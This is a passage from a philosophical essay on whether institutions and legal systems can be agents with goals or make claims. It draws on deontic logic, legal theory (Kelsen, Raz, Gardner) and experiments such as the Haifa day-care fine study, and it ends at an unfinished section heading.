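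To get from a rule to a result, Jones and Sergot add an operator Dₛ, where Dₛp means that p is a constraint of institution s, or roughly that p holds as far as s is concerned. Let p now stand for the inspector's signing and q for the debt. The derivation has four steps:

1. The railway has the rule p ⇒ₛ q, and the inspector signs, so p is true.
2. If something on the left-hand side of a counts-as rule really happens, it also holds in the institution. This gives Dₛp.
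3. Every counts-as rule is among the institution's constraints. This gives Dₛ(p → q).
4. Whatever follows from things that hold in the institution also holds there. This gives Dₛq.

The conclusion is Dₛq, not just q. The student owes the money as far as the railway is concerned, but a court might disagree.

The derivation does not refer to the railway's beliefs or wants. The railway does appear as an agent in Eₛ, but Sergot points out that such operators can cover things that someone brings about unintentionally or by chance, so "the railway sees to it that she owes 60 euros" needn't attribute any purpose to it. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's later system, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, can also express that an agent is playing a given role, which is needed to distinguish the inspector's acts on duty from his acts as a passenger on his day off.

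Boella and van der Torre could reply that Dₛ is a belief under another name. It obeys two principles logicians commonly use for belief: it extends to the consequences of what it covers, and it never covers a contradiction. In their model, the same counts-as rules are beliefs of the system, and the choice of name makes little difference to working out who has which obligations.

Jones and Sergot's logic has nothing that corresponds to goals, so one can derive what follows if the inspector signs, but not whether he will sign. In Boella and van der Torre's game, the railway's ranking of its goals determines that it will fine the student. To predict the fine without giving the railway goals, one has to add the inspector's own motives, such as his wish to keep his job.

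### A railway that outlives its staff

Suppose that every inspector, clerk and manager at a railway is replaced over forty years. The railway still fines free riders, and passengers still consider it the same railway. If its acts were only the acts of the people who set it up, it could not have fined anyone since they left.

Ludwig replies that new staff help authorise the arrangements by joining. An inspector who takes the job accepts the organisation's posts and their powers, much as people accept contracts without reading the fine print. Even if newcomers had no part in the authorisation, Ludwig adds, this would show only that a group can act without every member contributing. It wouldn't show that a group-level agent exists, because "only individual agency is required at any stage" of setting up and maintaining the roles.

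The post of inspector was also designed to pass from one holder to the next, and there are rules for filling it, whereas a custom such as eating with chopsticks lasts because each generation copies the one before. Surviving a change of people is weak evidence of agency, since a queue outside a bakery can last all morning after everyone in it has changed, and nobody considers the queue an agent.

A railway where everyone is cynical is harder for Ludwig to explain. He allows a person to hold a role by publicly accepting it, even insincerely, and he notes that organisations use rewards and punishments to keep such people at work. But he also holds that the powers of a role reside entirely in the community's acceptance. Suppose nobody on the railway, staff or passengers, is sincerely committed to the fare rules, and each person goes along with them only because he expects trouble from the others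 if he doesn't. If acceptance has to be sincere, the inspector has lost his power, even though the fines continue as before. If it is enough that people keep responding as expected, he still has it, but then acceptance is hardly more than the recognition that Tummolini and Castelfranchi describe. In either case only people act, so the example casts doubt only on Ludwig's account of the attitudes they need to have.

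### Rules that nobody has in mind

In *Intentional compliance with normative systems*, the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor (2012) observes that large normative systems, such as the law, successfully direct people's thoughts and actions although no individual has the whole system in mind. He treats this as a challenge to theories that explain norms by what is in people's minds, such as the one that Castelfranchi developed with Rosaria Conte. For example, the student has never heard of most of the railway's rules, so she can't be following them because she accepts each one.

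Sartor's solution is that people handle a large system differently from an isolated norm. Someone who endorses an isolated norm, such as not talking during a film, has to keep it in memory. With a large system, she adopts a general intention to comply with the whole system, which gives her a motive to act once she has established that the system makes a particular act obligatory. For example, if the student wants to take her bicycle on a morning train, she looks up the rule, finds that bicycles aren't allowed until nine, and waits. She needs only the general intention and a way of finding the rule.

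People can adopt this intention for different reasons, such as self-interest, altruism or morality. The intention also helps explain how a new official can have power immediately. If the law creates a post of cycling officer tomorrow, its holder can direct people who have never heard of the post, because they already intend to comply with whatever the system requires. Sartor therefore argues that a normative system can use this general intention to extend people's powers as well as constrain them.

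His solution fits well with the view that only people act. The rules that nobody remembers are in statutes, manuals and databases, and people consult them when they need to. Nobody knows every number in a telephone directory either, but that is no reason to think the directory knows them. But the solution assumes that there is a fact about what the system requires. If one railway notice bans all vehicles from the carriages and another allows folding bicycles, looking up the rules won't settle what the student should do. She needs a ruling from someone with the power to give one, and until then there may be no answer.

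Sartor's complier resembles the respectful agent in Boella and van der Torre's model, who puts the system's goals before her own. The two would behave alike wherever the rules are clear. But suppose the rules require the student to show a ticket, and her phone dies after she has bought one. If she intends only to do what is obligatory, she has failed and may think it right to pay the fine, but if she is trying to fulfil the railway's goals, she can reasonably think she has already done so, because the railway's goal was to collect her fare and she has paid it.

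### Doing without the system's attitudes

Boella and van der Torre agree with Ludwig that a normative system acts only through people, but they dispute whether one can stop attributing beliefs and goals to the system without losing an explanation.

It seems that we can explain an ordinary fine without saying that the railway acts. The inspector has a power that other people recognise and his own reasons for using it, and a rule settles what his signature counts as. The ticket on the dead phone is less straightforward. A clerk may cancel the fine because she thinks the railway wants fares and not punishment for its own sake. The railway's goal then appears in the explanation, but only as something the clerk believes in. Similarly, a child may tidy his room in December because he thinks Father Christmas wants him to. We can explain the tidy room without Father Christmas existing, and we can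 explain the clerk's decision without the railway wanting anything.

The best case for keeping the system's attitudes is that many railways may respond alike even though their staff have different motives. Suppose one railway's managers earn a share of the ticket revenue, while another is run by civil servants on fixed salaries who follow an old regulation linking patrols to lost fares. When free riding increases, both railways send out more inspectors. Someone who rejects the system's goals can explain each response correctly, but the two explanations have little in common. Boella and van der Torre can explain both by saying that the railway wants people to pay, and can predict that a third railway with the same goal will also respond in some way. Dropping the goal therefore loses an explanation if railways keep reaching this result by different means, whatever their staff want. But if a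 railway stops responding as soon as its managers no longer care about revenue, the goal belonged to the managers.

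## Whether rules can have aims or make claims of their own

Some critics would deny that a railway had a goal even if it kept responding regardless of what its staff wanted, because they think a normative system is not the kind of thing that can have goals. On their view, a fare rule cannot want passengers to pay, just as a recipe cannot want someone to bake a cake. Legal philosophers have mostly debated this by asking whether the law itself can claim anything, such as a right to obedience.

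### The state as a figure of speech

Lawyers have long talked about the state as a person. Strobeyko's *Specters of Man* traces the habit from Hobbes, who called the state a person "by fiction" that needed people to act for it. Later writers on the law of nations, such as Pufendorf and Vattel, said it had a will and intellect of its own. The jurists Bluntschli and Gierke went furthest and saw the state as a living organism that absorbed the individuals in it.

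The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen opposed this tradition. His *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) calls the state "nothing but the personification of 'its' law". In his view, a community is just a system of rules about how people treat each other, and people belong to it by being subject to those rules. "France punished a thief" means that someone whom French law designates did to the thief what that law prescribes. Kelsen calls this person an organ of the legal order.

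Ludwig would describe the punishment similarly, but he traces the official's power to the people who accept it, whereas Kelsen traces it to another rule. For Kelsen, an armed bandit's demand for cash doesn't bind anyone, because no norm authorises him to make it. The inspector's fine is valid because of the fare rules, which are valid because of a statute, which is valid because of the constitution. The chain ends in a basic norm, which lawyers presuppose. Nobody's wishes are part of this chain, and if a statute records its makers' motives, Kelsen counts them as legally irrelevant content.

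He also calls law a means and not an end. Law, morality and religion all forbid murder, but only law does so by authorising a particular person to use force against the murderer. People may use this technique to keep the peace, but peace is then their end rather than the law's.

Kelsen's translation works better for acts than for wants. "The railway fined her" can become "someone whom the rules authorise fined her" with no apparent loss of meaning. "The railway wants passengers to pay" could become "the rules require passengers to pay", but that would be true even if the railway had never employed an inspector. Kelsen accepts this result for obligations. He holds that a law against theft is still valid when the thief escapes, and that a single norm normally stays valid without being effective, as long as people on the whole obey and apply the legal order it belongs to. For Boella and van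 der Torre, by contrast, a rule that officials have stopped applying is no longer a goal of the system. So we cannot tell what, if anything, the system is trying to achieve just from knowing which rules are valid.

### Whether law can claim authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that law necessarily claims legitimate authority, and that this is a moral claim. Bix explains in *What Does Law Claim?* that Raz found evidence for this in the language of the law and in the conduct of legal institutions, which are called "authorities", regard themselves as entitled to impose obligations, and hold that people owe them allegiance. Raz also argued that people can give selfish reasons for their own conduct, but need moral reasons to tell others in good faith what they must do. If an inspector told the student to pay because he wanted a bonus, he would not have given her a reason to pay. Raz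 accepted that the law's claim can be false, as when a dictatorship claims legitimate authority it doesn't have.

Ronald Dworkin answered in 2002 that a claim needs someone to make it. Law is not a person, so talk of its claims must be a figure of speech or shorthand for what officials claim. If it is shorthand, Dworkin thought, Raz was wrong about what officials claim. For example, Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, believed that law could not create moral obligations, so he could hardly have claimed moral authority for it.

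Gardner (2012), in *How Law Claims, What Law Claims*, defends Raz partly by replying that people can claim things they don't believe. A confidence trickster who pretends to collect money for the poor claims to be helping them, just as a charity worker does. Holmes may have talked about duties in court because that was his job, or without noticing what his words implied.

Gardner also denies that a survey of officials could refute Raz, because making moral claims on the law's behalf is part of what makes an act official. A senior judge can give official orders by telephone, in pyjamas, outside working hours, so their official status doesn't depend on her robes or courtroom. Holmes wasn't speaking for the law when he debunked legal talk of duties in a law journal. This reply makes Raz's thesis rather too hard to refute. Suppose a judge wrote in an otherwise ordinary judgment that the law had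 no moral force but that the defendant had to pay anyway. Gardner would have to say that she had stopped speaking for the law, even though bailiffs would still collect the money.

Gardner's last reply concerns personification. He thinks some groups are "concerted agents", which do things that their members intend the group to do but can't do alone. For example, each player in an orchestra plays a part, and the orchestra plays the symphony. He counts legislatures, courts and companies as concerted agents too, but not legal systems. A legal system does things that no official does, such as regulating almost every area of people's lives, but nobody intends this result. It is a by-product of many people's more modest intentions, as the actions of markets are.

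Claiming is different, because a claim has to be intentional. Gardner therefore identifies the law's claims with certain claims of its officials. When a judge claims that a defendant is morally bound to pay, the law makes the same claim. He thinks attributing claims to the law is more than shorthand, because any explanation of what a legal official is must mention that she speaks on behalf of the law. This view gives the law a kind of agency, but one that depends entirely on what officials do, and he doubts that it amounts to treating the law as a person.

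However, speaking on behalf of something doesn't always make it a speaker. A campaigner may speak on behalf of a forest, but the forest claims nothing. Gardner could answer that the law, unlike a forest, identifies its own representatives. But the rules of Monopoly also provide for a banker, and Gardner accepts that Monopoly makes claims through its banker. He says these aren't moral claims, because adding a rule to the game has no important effect on anyone. If a board game can make claims in this sense, making such claims is not evidence of having a mind.

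### Whose claims they are

Neil MacCormick thought that "the law claims" was a category mistake if meant literally and unhelpful if meant as a metaphor. As Bix reports his argument, a legal system is a state of affairs, states of affairs have no intentions, and any claim belongs to the lawmaker. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who holds that law claims to be correct, conceded that strictly speaking only people can make claims, but added that judges and litigants still rely on the idea of the law's claim when they work out what the law requires.

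Bix isn't persuaded by MacCormick. People talk comfortably about the claims of governments, unions and companies, and he sees no obvious reason not to talk about legal systems in the same way. But a union usually has a procedure for deciding what it claims, while a legal system has many officials who may contradict each other. Later courts may treat an official's decision as good law even though she exceeded her powers, and a higher court may overrule an official who stayed within his. Bix therefore concludes that one can't simply equate the law's claims with those of particular officials.

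Gardner can deal with some of these conflicts by narrowing what the law claims. If an inspector tells the student that she legally owes 60 euros and the appeals clerk tells her she owes nothing, one of them has made a mistake. The law can't make this mistake, because she legally owes whatever she owes according to the law. So Gardner attributes both statements to the officials rather than to the law. On his view, the law claims only that the obligations it creates are morally binding.

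Officials can claim that a law is morally binding even if they think it should never have existed. In a 1983 English case about a fire in a shed, Lord Justice Goff said that he was unhappy with his conclusion but that precedent bound him to reach it. Gardner thinks this is why Raz was right to say that law claims authority and Alexy was wrong to say that it claims correctness.

Kenneth Himma, another legal philosopher, had more basic doubts. According to Gardner, Himma agreed with Dworkin that nobody makes a moral claim on the law's behalf unless some officials or citizens have a favourable moral attitude to the law. Himma thought the best hope of defending the idea that law makes claims was to treat law as an artificial agent, much like a company, a comparison Gardner rejects. He also argued that there was no evidence that officials claim people have a duty to obey the law whatever it requires.

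Van der Vossen, in *Assessing Law's Claim to Authority*, tries to meet such doubts without positing a mysterious agent. He holds that the law claims a power to impose obligations, even if it treats some of its rules, such as those it never enforces, as imposing none. His evidence is that legal requirements present themselves as binding and that officials' jobs consist in issuing and upholding them. He also points out that people call a sports team aggressive, even though its players have changed over the years, because it is useful to do so. This is a sensible defence of a way of talking, and Boella and van der Torre could defend talk of goals in much the same way. But they and a critic like MacCormick never really disagreed about whether such talk is useful.

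Spector (2019) argues in *A Pragmatic Reconstruction of Law's Claim to Authority* that law claims authority through what its officials presuppose. Someone who asks a student whether she has stopped riding without a ticket presupposes, without saying so, that she used to do it. Similarly, on Spector's account, officials who use legal language to impose duties, and who speak as people committed to those duties, presuppose that they have moral authority.

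Spector does not read every official statement about authority as a moral claim. He thinks the High Court in London was only identifying the valid source of law when it said in 2016 that legislation by the Crown in Parliament was supreme. But he reads a 1415 decree of the Council of Constance as a moral claim. Three men claimed to be pope at the time, and the council declared that everyone, even a pope, had to obey it because its power came directly from Christ.

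Spector also holds that blatant immorality can cancel the presupposition, so a sufficiently wicked regime might make no claim to moral authority. This is hard to reconcile with Raz's view that law necessarily claims such authority. An advantage of Spector's account is that it needs no speaker other than the officials, and it explains why they can make the claim without stating it.

### Why claims are not evidence of goals

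A press officer authorised to speak for a railway can claim on its behalf that it wants every train to leave on time. But if nobody there does anything about delays, the railway isn't pursuing punctuality. Gardner defends Raz by distinguishing claims from beliefs, and claims can be distinguished from goals in the same way.

A railway can also pursue a goal it has never announced. Its managers may adjust fares every few months to discourage short journeys at rush hour, while its notices mention only fairness. So whether Gardner or MacCormick is right about the law's claims makes little difference to Boella and van der Torre, unless having a goal requires the same kind of intention as making a claim.

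Gardner's comparison of legal systems with markets is a stronger objection to models that give legal systems goals. If nobody intends the broad effects of a legal system, it seems wrong to call those effects its goals. But some systems may still have procedures for noticing and correcting such effects, and Gardner accepts that the legislatures and courts inside a legal system act intentionally.

### The rule about long bags

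Raz's position on whether law has aims is unclear. Bix notes that Raz wrote in a single book both that law by its nature has a moral task and that it has no specific function. The question is easier to approach through a single rule. Suppose that in 1925 a railway required passengers to put any bag longer than a metre in the last carriage, because the porters worked there. Inspectors still enforce the rule, although the porters left in 1960, the people who made it are dead, and nobody at the railway knows why it exists.

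The rule's makers wanted to help the porters. That remains a fact about the rule's history, but it no longer guides anyone. A student who tried to predict from the rule's purpose how the railway would treat her folded bicycle might conclude that the rule was meant to help the porters, and her prediction would be useless.

The rule may still have a function. Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The functions of institutions*, use an account of function that the philosopher Larry Wright developed for biology. On this account, a thing has the function F if it is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of its being there. The heart, for example, is there because it circulates blood, and blood circulates because the heart is there. Hindriks and Guala argue that institutions persist because they help people cooperate. In their example, two drivers often meet at a crossroads. It is unfair if one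 of them always gives way, and they sometimes crash if each tosses a coin. A traffic light is both safe and fair, and since both drivers are better off following it, the arrangement tends to last.

In the case of the long bags, suppose that every few years managers scrap the rules that have caused delays or complaints. The bag rule has survived because it keeps most of the doors clear and so has never caused trouble. Its function is then to keep the doors clear, even if nobody has noticed this. But if it survives only because nobody has read that page since 1960, clear doors are a lucky effect and not its function. Crediting a rule with a function therefore requires knowing why it survived as well as what it does. Hindriks and Guala concede that they know of no satisfactory general account of how institutions first emerge.

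Hindriks and Guala also distinguish this kind of function from the value an institution serves, such as fairness, which people use to judge and redesign it. Neither the function nor the value has to match what the participants want. A university may spread knowledge although its professors care about prestige, its staff see their work as just another job and its president prefers her pet projects. They use this example against the philosopher Seumas Miller, who held that an institution's function is an end its participants share. They even allow someone to take the design stance towards an institution nobody designed, by giving it a purpose it ought to serve. This is useful to a reformer, but the assigned purpose doesn't predict what the institution will do.

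Whether the railway has a goal depends on what happens when the rule stops working. Suppose the railway buys new trains on which the last carriage has the narrowest doors. Long bags now block those doors, and trains leave late. If the rule stays and the delays continue, the railway isn't using the rule to pursue punctual departures, whatever function the rule used to have. If the timetable office notices the delays, tries putting long bags in the first carriage and then tries a luggage rack, the railway is changing its means to reach an end, even if nobody in the office knows anything about 1925.

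In that case the goal belongs to the railway and not to the rule, because the rule is what the railway replaces. Boella and van der Torre's model would record "long bags go in the last carriage" as a goal for as long as inspectors enforced it. That is enough to predict that a student who leaves her bag by the wrong door will be fined. To predict that the railway will drop the rule, the model also needs the goal of punctual departures, which nobody could learn from reading the rule.

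### Laws as things people make

A legal system may get its aims the way a hammer gets its purpose, from the people who made it. Burazin (2016), in *Can There Be an Artifact Theory of Law?*, argues that legal systems are artefacts. An artefact needs an author who intends to make something of a certain kind, has a roughly correct idea of that kind, and largely succeeds. A legal system is also an *institutional* artefact, so a community has to recognise it, and it stops existing if people generally disregard its rules. It is abstract too, because no physical object counts as the legal system the way a piece of paper counts as money.

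According to Burazin, the community supplies a general idea of what a legal system is and recognises certain people as officials. The officials, whom he regards as the true authors, turn that idea into a particular system through their shared practice of identifying valid rules.

An obvious objection is that many legal systems grew up gradually. Burazin replies that authorship can be collective, take a long time, and include the people who sustain and use a system as well as those who started it. He also thinks a habit becomes an institution only when somebody gives it a recognisable form. This is plausible when a convention drafts a constitution, but less so when judges begin to defer to an assembly just because consistent verdicts save trouble. Burazin would say the judges show an intention to create a legal system once they regard their deference as a rule, but they may have intended only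 to get through their cases.

If people who sustain a rule count among its authors, the rule about long bags can acquire a new purpose when the present managers notice that it keeps the doors clear and retain it for that reason. But this would be the managers' purpose. Burazin's theory doesn't give the law as a whole an aim either, because it requires a legal system's authors to intend to make one, but not to have any particular result in mind.

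The theory doesn't exclude goals either. A chess program is an artefact, like a hammer, but it changes its moves in response to its opponent's. Showing that people made something therefore doesn't establish whether it adjusts what it does.

### A bookshop with purposes but no goals

In *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, the computer scientists Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021) found a way to write purposes into an institution without treating it as an agent. In their example, a program called Bob enters an online bookshop with the goal "have a book". The shop has the constitutive rule that a transfer counts as payment. Bob can learn from this rule which action is a payment, but not that a payment will get it a book. Other programs, written by different people, have the same goal in different words, such as Alice's "get a book" and François's "obtenir a book".

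Their solution is to attach a list of purposes to each of the shop's status functions, such as "payment". Bob can then reason in three steps:

1. He looks for his goal among the listed purposes and finds it under "payment".
2. He looks up what counts as a payment in this shop and finds that a transfer does.
3. He makes a transfer.

If Bob later visits a library, he can look up the same purpose and find a different action, such as signing for a loan. The purposes are in a separate document, so a developer can admit a new kind of program by editing that document without changing the constitutive rules. Cunha and colleagues evaluate the idea with worked examples and leave implementation to future work. Some of the work has only moved, since somebody still has to enter François's wording in the list.

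A developer writes down the purposes, which are the interests of the programs that use the shop. The shop itself has no goals. If a fault stopped transfers from leading to books, the document would still list "have a book" under "payment" until somebody corrected it. So an institution can have explicit purposes that agents can reason with, without having any goals.

This has a drawback, because Bob can't learn from the document how the shop will respond if he takes a book without paying. Boella and van der Torre gave the system its own goals to answer such questions. A fine would also be awkward to include in a list of users' interests. The student has no interest in being fined, although passengers who pay their fares may have an interest in her paying too, so the list would have to show whose purposes it contained.

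### Rules that provide for their own revision

The best reply to the charge of confusing rules with persons is that a system that revises its rules when they fail does more than serve a function. Kelsen himself supplies part of this reply when he points out that law regulates its own creation. One legal norm determines how officials make another and sometimes what it may contain, whereas a tool such as a hammer includes no procedure for its own revision. Suppose a railway's rules require a yearly count of free riders. If the count exceeds one passenger in twenty, the board must change either the fines or the inspections, and it must try something else if the next count is no better. The rules then contain the standard of failure, and board members can apply it even if they care only about their fees.

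Revisions to a system's rules are evidence that it has a goal only if they depend on whether earlier measures worked. A power to change the rules is not enough, since successive parliaments can use it to lower fares and then raise them again. Even regular revision may have no goal behind it. A fine for fare evasion that rises with inflation changes every year, but it would rise in the same way if nobody ever evaded a fare.

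A normative system is more than its rulebook, though a critic can still object that people count the free riders and vote on the fines while the rules do nothing. MacCormick's remark about states of affairs applies more clearly to a set of norms alone than to a set of norms together with a board that has to act on them. Someone who accepts this can still agree with Ludwig that the board members are the only agents involved. The disagreement then shifts from whether rules can have aims to whether the norms and board together count as an agent in addition to the board members.

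### Where a norm is located

Petracca and Gallagher, in *Norms are relational* (2025), question the view that rules exist separately from people. They are enactivists, who think that cognition consists in active engagement with the world and not mainly in representing it. They ask where a norm is located when, for example, a traffic warden stops the cars at a crossroads. If the norm is a piece of mental or written content, there must be copies of it in many places, including the warden's head, every driver's head, the law books and the driving manuals.

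Petracca and Gallagher prefer to locate the norm in the practice itself, the coordinated activity of the warden, drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If no warden were there and a passer-by saw children in the road and held up her hand, most drivers would stop, although no rule tells them to obey her. Petracca and Gallagher think norms generally begin this way and people write some of them down later. They add that a legal system would collapse without its judges, clerks, lawyers and defendants.

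If they are right, a norm is more than a sentence, so it is misleading to object that a rule can't want anything because it is only a sentence. But this doesn't give the norm a goal. After a crash near a school, drivers may all start to slow down there, and the practice will then have changed in response to a bad result. Yet one driver may be afraid of hurting a child and another of damaging his car, and the practice as a whole may have no aim.

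The account also works better for crossroads than for statutes. If a railway's board adopts a rule on Friday that takes effect on Monday, the rule applies to the first passenger on Monday morning, before anyone has practised it. A student who looks up whether she can take her bicycle on the train is relying on a text. Petracca and Gallagher grant that codified law is a complex case, but maintain that practice is enough to explain even institutions with many explicit rules, such as parliaments.

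Petracca and Gallagher also argue that one can't always separate an institution from its environment, which complicates judging the institution by how well it fits that environment. For instance, people use a legal system to solve a problem with a business partner, but the legal system is also part of the situation in which the problem arises. This makes it harder to identify a system's goals by checking whether it keeps adjusting its means until it gets a certain result. A railway that wants fewer passengers without valid tickets can send out more inspectors, or it can start counting unstamped tickets as valid. The change to the ticket rules would bring the number down overnight without any passenger doing anything differently. To find out whether the railway is pursuing something beyond its own classifications, an observer should check a result that the rules don't define, such as fare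 revenue or the number of people injured at the doors.

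## What experiments and simulations show about treating institutions as agents

Fare revenue or injury figures can help show whether a particular railway has a goal. Researchers have also tested some of the broader claims behind the agent model. Psychologists and philosophers have studied whether people think of collective bodies as having minds, economists have measured how people respond to a new fine, and computer scientists have built institutions that revise their own rules.

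### Companies that want things but feel nothing

Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about consciousness*, asked people how natural various sentences about a company called Acme Corp. sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Sentences that attributed conscious experiences to the company sounded less natural than those that attributed other mental states. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, report the averages. The sentence that Acme intends to release a new product averaged 6.6, and sentences about what it believes, wants, knows or has decided all averaged more than 5. Sentences about experiences averaged between 2.1, for vividly imagining a purple square, and 4.7.

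Knobe and Prinz also found that "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" only 2.8. They concluded that people will ascribe regret to a company as long as nobody implies that it feels anything. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence included what the regret was about, "its recent decision". When they moved that phrase to the other sentence, "feeling regret about its recent decision" scored 3.9 and plain "regrets" scored 3.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

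The main pattern held up better. When 51 students rated the original ten sentences, those about beliefs, intentions and the like scored between 5.6 and 6.5, and those about experiences between 1.6 and 4.0. Sytsma and Machery doubt that this has much to do with consciousness. People may just notice that a company can't smile or laugh. The dispute hardly affects Boella and van der Torre's model, which needs only beliefs, desires and goals.

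A sentence can sound natural without anyone believing it, though. People say the sun is trying to come out without thinking that it is making an effort, and they might use "Acme wants" as shorthand for what Acme's managers want. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested the shorthand explanation by giving eight short stories to 116 students and staff at Yale. In one story, some members of a community association want punk at an event and others want classical music, so the association settles on classic rock. Some participants had to say whether the association preferred classic rock, and others whether any or all of its members did.

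In the four stories of this kind, participants on average agreed that the group had the mental state, and they agreed significantly less that any member had it. The reverse happened in the other four stories. For example, all the members of a history society might want to fight the death penalty, but participants were less willing to say that the society did. So people don't always treat a group's attitudes as a summary of its members' attitudes.

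Jenkins and colleagues then scanned the brains of 19 people while they read short statements. A statement might say that a man called George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was falling, that United Food Corp. was sure of it, or that the statistics showed it. Three brain regions that respond when people think about other minds were more active for the man and the company than for the statistics, with no significant difference between the man and the company. The results were the same when participants had to predict what the man or the company would do, for instance recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the incident.

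With so few participants, the study could have missed a small difference. Jenkins and colleagues also can't rule out that people were thinking about the company's employees. Even so, the results support Boella and van der Torre's claim that people understand institutions by reusing their ability to understand each other.

These findings don't support the further claim that institutions have minds. The researchers located the three regions using stories about characters such as Sarah, who thinks her shoes are under the dress. The regions responded to Sarah's belief even though she is fictional, so their activity can't show that the subject of a story really has beliefs. Knobe, writing in *Scientific American*, describes later work in which people ascribed exactly the same pattern of mental states to God and to Google. Such answers can't settle whether Google has a mind any more than they can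 settle whether God exists.

Thinking of a group as an agent may also lead people to overlook the minds of its members. Waytz and Young (2011), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more mind people ascribe to a group, the less they ascribe to its members. For example, a passenger who thinks hard about what the railway wants may overlook the inspector's own reasons for acting.

### Harm, blame and intention

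People also judge groups' side effects much as they judge those of individuals. In 2003 Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect of someone's action intentional if it is bad than if it is good. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, looked for the same effect with a company board that starts a profitable programme and declares that it doesn't care at all about the environment. Of the 65 participants, those who read that the programme harmed the environment gave an average rating of 7.48, on a scale from 0 to 8, for agreement that the board had harmed it intentionally. Those who read that the programme helped the environment gave an average of 1.29 for agreement that the board had helped it intentionally. Another 75 people gave the board 7.23 for blame when the programme harmed the environment and 3.45 for praise when it helped.

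To test whether participants were judging the board itself or only the people on it, Michael and Szigeti named three board members in an experiment with 411 participants. They told some participants that all three members supported the programme, and others that all three opposed it but had to follow the board's standard procedure. The members' average score for blame or praise was 5.92 when they supported the programme and 5.22 when they opposed it. The board's score hardly changed, at 6.19 and 6.22. Michael and Szigeti conclude that people sometimes treat a group as an agent in its own right, but acknowledge that people may be wrong to do so.

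Other researchers later repeated this experiment with 650 people in the United States and again found that participants were more willing to call harm intentional than help. But nearly half the participants rated the board's intentions the same as its members', and the members' opposition lowered the ratings of both. People seem to differ about whether a board is anything more than its members.

These judgments are also a poor guide to goals. The board in the story wanted profit and would have had no reason to change the programme if it had turned out not to harm the environment, yet participants called the harm intentional. If a railway's fines fell mainly on poor passengers, many people would probably say that the railway was hurting them intentionally, even if nobody at the railway had ever adjusted anything to produce that effect.

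All these experiments were about companies, boards and other organisations rather than statutes or sets of fare rules, so they provide no direct evidence about bodies of norms, to which Boella and van der Torre also apply the agent metaphor. A simple experiment could ask people how natural they find the sentences "The fare rules want passengers to pay" and "The railway wants passengers to pay". If people found the first much stranger, that would suggest that they think of the organisation as the agent and the rules as something it uses.

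### A fine that made parents later

The agent model is also supposed to predict behaviour. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found a case in which a new fine increased violations. This is unexpected, because someone who expects a fine for breaking a rule has an added reason to keep it.

They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, or a little under three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a control group. At the beginning of week seventeen, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation. Averaging the figures for the individual centres gives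 the following numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose over the first few weeks of the fine, settled at nearly twice its original level and stayed high after the fine ended. The small further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant.

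Parents were sure that the centre would notice if they were late, so a low chance of detection can't explain the result. In Boella and van der Torre's terms, a selfish parent who values an extra half hour at more than 10 shekels will come late and pay. This fits the weeks with the fine, but before the fine the same parent could have come late without paying. A respectful parent, who puts the centre's goals first, would have tried to be on time throughout. So neither type fits the whole study unless the fine changed the parents' type or beliefs.

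Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is that the fine changed parents' beliefs. The contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually respond to frequent lateness with something serious, such as excluding the child. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which a severe owner can exclude a child and a mild owner can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which type they face, so they keep their delays moderate. A small fine reveals that the owner is mild, and parents then come as late as they like. Cancelling the fine doesn't make the owner seem more severe, so lateness stays high.

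On this explanation, parents are selfish throughout and do treat the centre as an opponent whose response they need to predict. Boella and van der Torre can accommodate this, since *Policy Management* defines obligations by what an agent believes about the system. But they would have to add a way for the agent to learn from a new norm, because the student in the railway game already knows what the railway wants and can do, and so learns nothing from the fine.

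The second explanation is that the fine changed the parents' motives. Before it, they may have seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse her patience. The fine made her help look like a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. On this account, respectful parents became selfish, although they may have respected the teacher and not the centre. The explanation accounts for lateness staying high after the fine was removed only if people continue to treat something as a commodity once it has had a price. Gneezy and Rustichini concede that needing three social norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

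Another of their experiments gives this explanation some support. They paid people a flat fee to answer questions from an intelligence test, and promised some of them an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer. The people promised extra money did worse than those who heard nothing about it. The participants had no punishment to fear, so the payment can't have lowered their scores by revealing a mild opponent.

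*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the original study in ten centres over eighteen weeks and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again when six centres introduced the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after they removed it. The increase was larger among families who had been late more often before the fine. This slightly favours the first explanation, because these parents seem more likely to have learned that nothing worse than a fine would happen than to have been considerate people who lost their scruples.

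Later survey experiments got the opposite result. People who imagined using such a centre said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. The results may differ because these people did not have weeks to learn how much lateness a centre would tolerate. The Haifa result is not a general law, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

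The owner of each Haifa centre was also its principal, so parents were dealing with a person who could decide how to treat them. Even if parents do reason about an opponent, then, this doesn't show that an institution is one.

### Institutions that rewrite their own rules

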